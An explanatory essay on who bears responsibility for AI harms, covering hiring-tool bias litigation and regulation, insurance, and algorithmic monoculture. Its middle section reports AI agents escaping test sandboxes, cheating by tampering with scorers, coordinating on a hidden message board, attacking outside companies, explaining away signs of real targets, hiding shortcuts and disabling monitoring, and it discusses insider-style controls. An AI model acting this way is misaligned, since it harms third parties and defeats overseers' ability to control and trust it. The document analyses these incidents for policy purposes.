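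The EEOC has left this area, so much depends on private lawsuits. The most important is the one Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join an age discrimination claim. She said the central issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to their lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026).

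Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Her reason was that Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their work history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law.

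If courts hold Workday liable in this case, the company that can fix the model will also have to answer for it, and one judgment could affect thousands of employers. But this route is slow. Three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday says the claims are false, its tools do not make hiring decisions, and it rigorously tests them for harm to protected groups.

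Few other applicants have sued, even though surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring. According to Claims Journal, experts have suggested that many applicants may not know when an employer uses AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

### Colorado's duty to look

Colorado nearly made companies that build or use high-risk AI responsible when it discriminates. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the state's 2024 AI Act would have required these companies to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments. A vendor would have had to look for discrimination before any applicant complained, and the state's attorney general could have penalised it for not doing so.

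The Colorado AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act.

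Colorado's new law still requires companies to keep records and tell people about automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law should help applicants who don't know that software rejected them, but they still have to discover any bias themselves.

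New York City requires employers to have the annual bias audits mentioned earlier, but enforcement has been poor. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Britain and the EU

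British and EU law call the same idea indirect discrimination. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer breaks the law if a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU directives contain a similar rule, and neither rule requires intent. Britain and the EU have not told their regulators to stop enforcing these rules.

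British public bodies also have a duty to consider discrimination in advance. South Wales Police used facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached this duty. The force lost on this point because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was. The ruling comes closer than anything in US federal law to requiring anyone to look for bias that no attacker caused, but the duty does not apply to ordinary private employers.

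Data protection law partly fills that gap. An organisation in Britain or the EU must assess the risks, and plan how to reduce them, before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Using a tool to rank job applicants would usually require this assessment. But the organisation carries out the assessment itself and normally doesn't have to publish it.

In 2023 the EU's highest court also extended responsibility to companies that produce scores. It ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, itself makes an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on its score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that ranks applicants for an employer. The EU's AI Act will add specific duties for recruitment systems when its delayed rules take effect.

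An individual can succeed with help from a regulator. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost his work with Uber Eats after the company's facial recognition checks repeatedly failed to match him. Britain's equality commission and a union funded his case, and Uber Eats settled in 2024. But Manjang knew which check had failed, whereas an applicant whom an AI system scored slightly lower would have no similar sign that something had gone wrong.

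### Products that do not work

Discrimination law does not help if a tool works equally badly for everyone. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji and colleagues (2022) argue that policymakers and scholars often assume AI products work when debating whether they are ethical. The researchers found many products on the market that did not. They attribute the assumption partly to marketing, and criticise AI's opponents for repeating it when warning about superhuman systems.

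Raji and colleagues sort the failures into four groups. Some products are built for impossible tasks, such as judging a person's character from a photograph. Others have engineering faults, fail in real conditions, or cannot do what the seller claims. The right remedy depends on the type of failure. An audit that found equal error rates for men and women would not help if the task were impossible, because the tool would be equally useless for both. The researchers argue that policymakers have overlooked existing legal tools, including consumer protection and product liability.

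Policymakers have since paid more attention. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) devoted a section to product functionality, with a table of the ways AI products fail. It warned that people may rely too much on a general-purpose system because they misunderstand what it can do, and that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk. It also noted that some faults appear only in real use, so even good tests cannot guarantee that a product works.

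In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on ordinary text, and ordered the company to have evidence for future claims. Requiring evidence is a useful remedy for Raji and colleagues' last group, but a company can avoid the requirement by promising less. A vendor that sells a poor hiring tool and says nothing about its accuracy is much harder to pursue, and the misjudged applicants are not its customers.

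### False answers in court

Courts have reached different results on false chatbot output. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled for a passenger who had sued Air Canada over its chatbot's advice on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline had put the chatbot on its website, and the passenger had lost money by relying on it.

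The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in the US state of Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. A developer that knows its model makes things up can therefore still win a particular case.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help some victims of faulty AI. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they need not prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the product's complexity would make a defect hard to prove, the court can presume a defect when the victim shows that one is likely.

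The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. A family could claim if an AI agent wiped their photographs. But the directive's preamble excludes discrimination and purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by a biased or unreliable hiring tool could not claim compensation under it. The preamble also counts software, but not information, as a product. This leaves room to argue over whether the directive covers a medical chatbot whose software runs perfectly but gives dangerous advice.

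### Who deals with it inside a company?

Responsibility within companies is often shared. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* survey of March 2025, respondents whose organisations used AI named an average of two leaders who oversaw AI governance. The chief executive was named by 28% and the board by 17%. Senior leaders have the authority to withdraw a tool, but a chief executive is unlikely to compare its selection rates across groups. When McKinsey repeated the survey later that year, nearly a third of respondents reported that inaccurate AI had caused their organisation problems.

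The company largely decides what happens after someone finds a bias. Amazon built a tool to scan CVs but abandoned it after finding that it favoured men for technical jobs, according to the Associated Press. The job site Indeed told the news agency that it would keep testing its hiring assistant for disparate impact after the EEOC stopped pursuing such cases. Both companies checked for bias without an attacker prompting them, but either could have chosen not to.

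### What insurers will pay for

Insurers can make companies more careful by charging more for higher risk, but cyber insurance covers the same kinds of events as the general security frameworks. A typical policy pays for responding to a data breach, recovering lost data, and income lost while systems are down. Some policies cover accidental outages as well as attacks. A biased tool that stays online and leaks no data would not normally trigger any of these payments. Employers can buy separate insurance against discrimination claims.

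Some insurers are trying to exclude AI from other policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, which applies to claims connected with almost any use of AI. An employer could therefore be insured against the theft of CVs but not against its AI misjudging them.

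Other insurers see a market in AI failures. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the company Armilla, for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. The insurer assesses the model first, so somebody looks for faults in advance. But the cover applies only if the model's performance falls below its original level, so bias that a hiring tool had from the start would not trigger it.

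### Does liability make anyone look?

The table applies the three tests of an owner to the bodies that might answer for the hiring tool.

| Body | Duty to look beforehand? | Power to fix it? | Who can hold it to account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC | No, and it has stopped pursuing unintended bias | Could sue, but has chosen not to | The president and Congress |
| US employer | Only in some places, such as New York City | Can drop the tool, but rarely retrain it | Applicants, in court |
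| US vendor | No general duty | Yes | Applicants, if cases like Workday's succeed |
| Private employer in Britain or the EU | Yes, through data protection assessments | Can drop the tool, but rarely retrain it | Courts and regulators |
| British public body | Yes, under equality and data protection law | Can drop the tool, but rarely retrain it | Courts and regulators |
| Insurer | No, but it may check before selling cover | Can only demand changes | Its customers and financial regulators |

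Most of these entries would be weaker for a tool that is merely inaccurate, because a rejected applicant usually has no right to a competent assessment.

The threat of a lawsuit can encourage a company to test its tools, but it can also discourage testing, because a company that finds a bias and fails to correct it has created evidence for the people who sue it, while one that never checks can say it did not know. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, try to correct this incentive by allowing a court to consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. They also require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, so an applicant who becomes suspicious later may still be able to find out what the tool did.

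## Is a misaligned model an attacker, an accident or neither?

Anti-discrimination law can hold an employer liable regardless of intent. Intent is harder to ignore when an AI agent pursues aims its developers did not intend, because the agent can behave much like a human intruder. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Several US states called this a security breach, OpenAI called it misalignment, and California blamed OpenAI's decisions about testing. Each description leads to a different fix and a different owner for the problem.

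### The model as an insider

Security teams already guard against insiders, people with legitimate access who may misuse it. Shah and colleagues apply the idea to AI. Google DeepMind first tries to train a model to have the right aims. As a second line of defence, it treats the model as an "untrusted insider", limiting what the model can reach and monitoring what it does. The company can do this without knowing whether the model is misaligned, just as a bank can limit what each cashier may do without suspecting anyone of theft.

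Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that models are insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies already give employees identities, restrict their privileges and log their activity. Nadella wants every company that uses AI to keep the controls on a model outside it, where the model cannot alter them. His seven rules also include an emergency brake, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*.

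The two versions differ on whether they include mistakes. Shah and colleagues picture an adversary and leave harm done unknowingly out of their plan, whereas Nadella's insider may simply be wrong. His version is closer to NIST's 2012 guide, which also covers honest mistakes.

Nadella also says that a company using a model must answer for what the model does, whatever the provider has promised. This gives the company's security team a clear job and the power to do it, since it can cut off the model's access. But he sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", so the team would be responsible for the damage but not for its cause. Microsoft also sells AI to other companies, and would benefit from a rule that makes users responsible.

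Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, would replace the separate categories of misuse and misalignment with one, "misaligned coalitions" of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argues that people will misuse AI agents mainly by telling them to go and do something. After that, a misused agent and a misaligned one look much the same, and defenders can monitor both in similar ways. A single category makes sense during an attack, but afterwards an engineer or a court needs to know whether the attack began with an order, a badly designed test or a fault in training.

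### The model as a design error

The opposing view starts with how developers train a model. They reward it for scoring well on some measure, but the measure is only a stand-in for what they want, so the model can learn to score well without doing what they want. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose the vendor of the job-ranking tool rewards it whenever recruiters accept its shortlist. The tool may learn to pick candidates whom recruiters tend to like, whether or not those candidates can do the job. Treating it as an insider threat would not help, because it reads only the CVs it is supposed to read and its activity log looks normal. The vendor has to change the reward, and neither the employer nor its security team can do that.

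A design error can produce a model that acts like an adversary. METR (2025) found AI systems cheating in its own tests and attributed this to misalignment, because the systems were aware that users did not want them to cheat and did it anyway. The accident view and the attacker view can therefore both be right about the same model. They differ on whether an investigator should look at the model's conduct or at the choices of the people who trained and tested it.

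### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment, but they escaped. According to OpenAI, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

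Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, told law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later. Its report in August showed that it had missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is a point in favour of attacker-centred security that a company defending itself against ordinary intruders caught misaligned agents that their developer had missed.

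OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at the company for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agent that started the board had concluded that it could not complete its task legitimately.

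According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They also tried to make their cheating look legitimate, though they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The insider view fits the cheating and the attempts to hide it, while the design-error view fits the motive, which was to get a good score on a test.

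OpenAI restricted the investigation to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the company's safeguards and OpenAI's internal investigation. Greenblatt notes that agents had used such message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. METR took no payment, so money did not compromise its independence, but the investigators could not examine the company's conduct.

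State officials described the incident in security terms but blamed OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into a "data breach" and OpenAI's lack of oversight (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the company had "badly managed a security test". Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly called the attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" (*When AI doesn’t know the target is real*).

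The lack of a human attacker did affect how people thought about punishment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably be a crime under US computer fraud law and lead to an indictment or sanctions. Hugging Face's chief executive, by contrast, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

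### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It published them on 30 July. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as severe.

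Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Anthropic instead diagnosed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

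The three models that Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. It kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck.

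Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying model. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers made that evidence clearer, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the AI knew. Opus 4.7's error about permission looks more like a mistake than Mythos 5's conduct does. But even with full transcripts and the ability to rerun the incidents and examine the model's internal workings, Anthropic found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state. If responsibility depended on what a model knew, the owner might change with each new analysis.

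To test the role of training, Anthropic ran nine models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight ordinary models attacked, but a version of Claude that researchers had trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that developers can produce a model that looks like an attacker through training. It does not establish what caused the real incidents, and Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

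Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, which supports McKerchar's emphasis on containment. But Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). Containment is therefore not enough if a model needs the internet to do its job.

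The company accepted blame for both its security and its model. TechSpot quotes it as describing a "failure of operational security" and conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned". It notified the affected organisations and set new requirements for its testing partners. It also agreed to an investigation by METR on much broader terms than OpenAI's, initially for eight weeks and with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

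### California blames the company

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In its complaint, the state dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is close to the design-error view, but it focuses more on the test than the training. The state does not have to prove what the agents intended, because its case is about what the company did.

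But the complaint also calls the models "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state uses the models' resemblance to attackers as evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then withheld details of those incidents.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the public. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000,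 which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Given Anthropic's incidents, that is a fair complaint about who got sued, but a weaker defence against the charge that the attack was foreseeable, since a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

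### Concealment caused by a training error

Developers could also accidentally teach a model to hide its behaviour, with no intrusion and no outside victim. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor's findings to train a model could lead it to conceal bad behaviour instead of stopping it. For example, if a developer wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts but mistakenly penalises it for mentioning them in its written reasoning, the model might mention shortcuts less often while taking just as many.

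Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would think the training was working. An investigator who treated the model as an insider threat might suspect it of deliberately hiding the rest, when the cause was a mistake in how people set up the training.

Only the developer could correct that mistake, and there would be no breach to prompt the developer to look for it. An outside security team could restrict the model's access to files or tools, but that would not undo what the penalty had taught the model.

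### What the new laws require

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. KQED reports that large developers must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but do not have to tell the public. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, and adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running.

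SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no one has been hurt. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such behaviour might qualify, but only if it increased the risk of a catastrophe.

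SB 53 makes large developers the owners of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. A large developer can retrain its model and must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves a gap for smaller incidents. California requires a hacked company to disclose the theft of personal data, but KQED points out that no comparable rule requires an AI developer to disclose that its model did the hacking.

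New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the incidents in 2026.

### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Treating a misaligned AI as an insider threat works best when the AI has to access something it should not in order to cause harm. It is less useful when the harm comes from work the AI is allowed to do.

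| Case | What was the model's error? | Would tighter access have helped? | Who could fix the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | They pursued a test score by cheating | Yes | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It wrongly assumed it had permission | Yes | Anthropic and its testing partner |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It explained away signs that its targets were real | Yes, unless the task required internet access | Anthropic |
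| A model penalised for mentioning shortcuts | It learned to keep quiet about them | No | The developer |
| A hiring tool that pleases recruiters | It learned the wrong goal | No | The vendor |

Nadella's version can handle errors a model doesn't know it is making, such as Opus 4.7's, because it limits the damage whatever the cause. Google DeepMind's version is designed around an adversary, so it is more likely to miss these errors. Neither version explains how the model came to behave as it did.

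The comparison with an employee also obscures who is responsible. An AI developer shapes its model's behaviour through training, whereas a bank does not create a dishonest cashier's character. The model also cannot go to prison, pay damages or answer to a court, as a cashier can. Calling the model an insider may help a security team contain it, but can make the developer look like the victim of a bad employee.

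According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and trace the most serious ones to the conditions of training and use, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such an investigation, so a developer can report an incident on time without finding out which of its own decisions caused it.

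## Can anyone own harms that no single actor causes?

A developer can at least retrain a misaligned model. But structural harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, so there may be nobody in a similar position to fix it.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argue that both categories cover only "the last step in a causal chain", either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policy then concentrates on deterring the person or repairing the system. They want analysts to also ask how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation shapes the technology.

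Railways illustrate how a technology can affect decisions even when it works and nobody misuses it. On one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking train timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war.

Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 illustrates how pressure on developers can make a technology less safe. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

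The Uber case shows that a structural cause does not rule out an owner. The engineers were under pressure, but Uber could have kept the emergency braking on, and a regulator could have required it to. A body can also own a harm without being at fault for it. An owner is therefore possible even if "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong, as Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, commented in the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*.

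### Accidents that nobody can design out

The sociologist Charles Perrow described another kind of harm without a culprit in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Several small failures can then combine into a disaster. An extra safety device may make things worse because it is another part that can interact with the rest.

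Perrow also explained why it is hard to put anyone in charge of such a system. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts interact in unforeseen ways, but tight coupling requires central control, and an organisation cannot fully provide both. He thought society should abandon the worst cases, nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

AI agents that trade with each other at high speed fit Perrow's description well, but hiring tools fit it badly because recruiters usually have time to step in and the harm can occur without any part failing.

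### Five employers and one model

Suppose that five employers each reject half of their applicants, and that their decisions are independent. Of 1,000 people who apply to all five, about 31 will be rejected by every employer (1,000 × 0.5⁵). If all five employers use the same model with the same pass mark, they make the same decision about each person, and the number rejected by every employer rises to 500.

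No employer could detect the change from its own figures. Each still rejects half of its applicants, and the average applicant still passes 2.5 of the five screenings. If the model passes men and women at the same rate, each employer also satisfies the four-fifths rule.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for this shared reliance on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the result "outcome homogenisation", where the same people get the same outcome everywhere. The paper hypothesises that outcomes also become more alike when separate systems share components, such as training data, so it may occur even when employers use different vendors.

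If just one of the five employers switched to an independent method with the same rejection rate, the share of people rejected everywhere would fall from 50% to 25%. If a second did the same, it would fall to 12.5%. But each employer may have good reason to keep the shared method.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate, using either a shared algorithm or their own less accurate ranking. If two firms use the same ranking, the second firm gets its second choice. If it had ranked the candidates itself, its favourite would often still be available. The algorithm can therefore be the better choice for each firm individually and still lead the firms to hire weaker candidates overall.

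### Measurements from one vendor

The best measurement so far comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which the researchers treat as rejections because employers rarely look at them further.

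Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Given the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have got none if the decisions had been independent, and about 42% if one model had made all four. The real market was therefore much closer to independence than to the five-employer example, though clearly not independent.

Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers. Repeated rejection more often happened because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days and different models weighted those results similarly.

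Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them (about 21 people) got no recommendation, far more than chance predicts. The 10% who failed at all four positions they applied for were about 3,600 people. Most applicants (84%) applied for just one position through pymetrics, so the data cannot show what happened when they applied elsewhere.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant passed at least 52, so nobody failed them all. The researchers then simulated people applying for more positions, but only ones connected to their original choices. An applicant would have needed 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

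For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker evidence against algorithms than it looks, because the economists had designed the CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even careful human recruiters working independently would often reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they cannot say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

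### Who could see it?

An employer sees only its own applicants, but a vendor can see the same person's results across many employers and can vary its models. The vendor is therefore the obvious candidate to own this harm, although it has no duty to check those results or vary its models.

Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons why US agencies are poorly equipped to step in:

- The people rejected everywhere may not share a race, sex, age or other characteristic that discrimination law protects.
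- The workforce data that agencies collect is aggregated and anonymous, so nobody can use it to follow one applicant from employer to employer.
- Measures of market concentration do not capture the problem, because one vendor's models may disagree with each other and rival vendors' models may agree.

The researchers suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, and that legislators consider giving independent researchers access to it. The EU already requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to data.

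Merging all of a vendor's data, however, can hide discrimination in individual positions. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when positions were examined separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. An auditor therefore has to examine each position separately to find discrimination, and also link data across positions to find people whom every model rejects.

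Some researchers doubt that monoculture needs an owner. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that combining the algorithms separate employers would have used can produce a single algorithm that performs at least as well, and often better. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an earlier model in which monoculture can leave employers worse off but applicants better off on average. These are good reasons not to ban shared tools. But a few people can lose every chance they had even when the average improves, which is why *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats monoculture as a severe bottleneck to opportunity.

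### Losing influence without a takeover

The same reasoning can extend from one labour market to a whole society. In a 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Companies replace workers with AI, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and officials hand decisions to AI, with each change making the others easier.

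*Position*, a version of the paper for the machine learning conference ICML, gives the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. Such a state has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. The researchers argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, and admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

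Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People have organised, protested and changed the rules when a technology threatened them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that people would still own the companies and collect the profits. On this view, the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. The post adds that a slow process gives society time to understand the problem and respond.

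Defenders reply that formal ownership does not guarantee control. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, for example, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. The objections still make it look less likely that humans will lose *all* influence, but they are less reassuring for people who own no shares in AI companies. The post itself accepts that power could become highly concentrated.

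Both objections also rely on somebody noticing the problem in time and being able to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing this risk must happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs. AI developers control little of that, which is why Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its plan.

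### What an owner could look like

Finance has bodies that monitor the whole financial system without looking for someone to blame. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators concentrated on whether individual banks were sound and missed dangers that the banks created together. Britain responded by setting up the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England. The table compares its powers with those of three bodies or projects that deal with AI.

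| Body or project | What it watches | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Policy Committee | The British financial system | It can direct regulators to raise banks' capital requirements or limit mortgage lending |
| EU AI Office | The most capable general-purpose AI models | Information, access for testing, and changes to a model or its withdrawal, backed by fines |
| British AI Security Institute's societal resilience team | How people and organisations use advanced AI | Nothing |
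| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Nothing |

The committee's approach to mortgages shows how this kind of ownership works. A large loan may be safe for the bank that makes it, but if too many households borrow heavily, they all cut their spending in a downturn and make it worse. The committee could act on this risk without anyone having to prove that a particular loan was wrong. In 2014 it recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. In 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders exceed that share if the total across all lenders stayed in line with the limit.

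British law also deals with shared suppliers. Under a 2023 act, the Treasury can designate a company, such as a cloud provider, whose failure could threaten the financial system. Financial regulators can then make rules for that company and demand information from it. Regulators with a similar power over hiring vendors could require each vendor to report how many applicants were rejected by every one of its clients they applied to.

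It would be harder to use in hiring than in banking, however. Banks need a licence and already send regulators detailed data, whereas employers need no licence to use a hiring tool. Regulators would also have to link applicants' records across companies, which raises privacy problems, and they would have to decide how much repeated rejection is too much.

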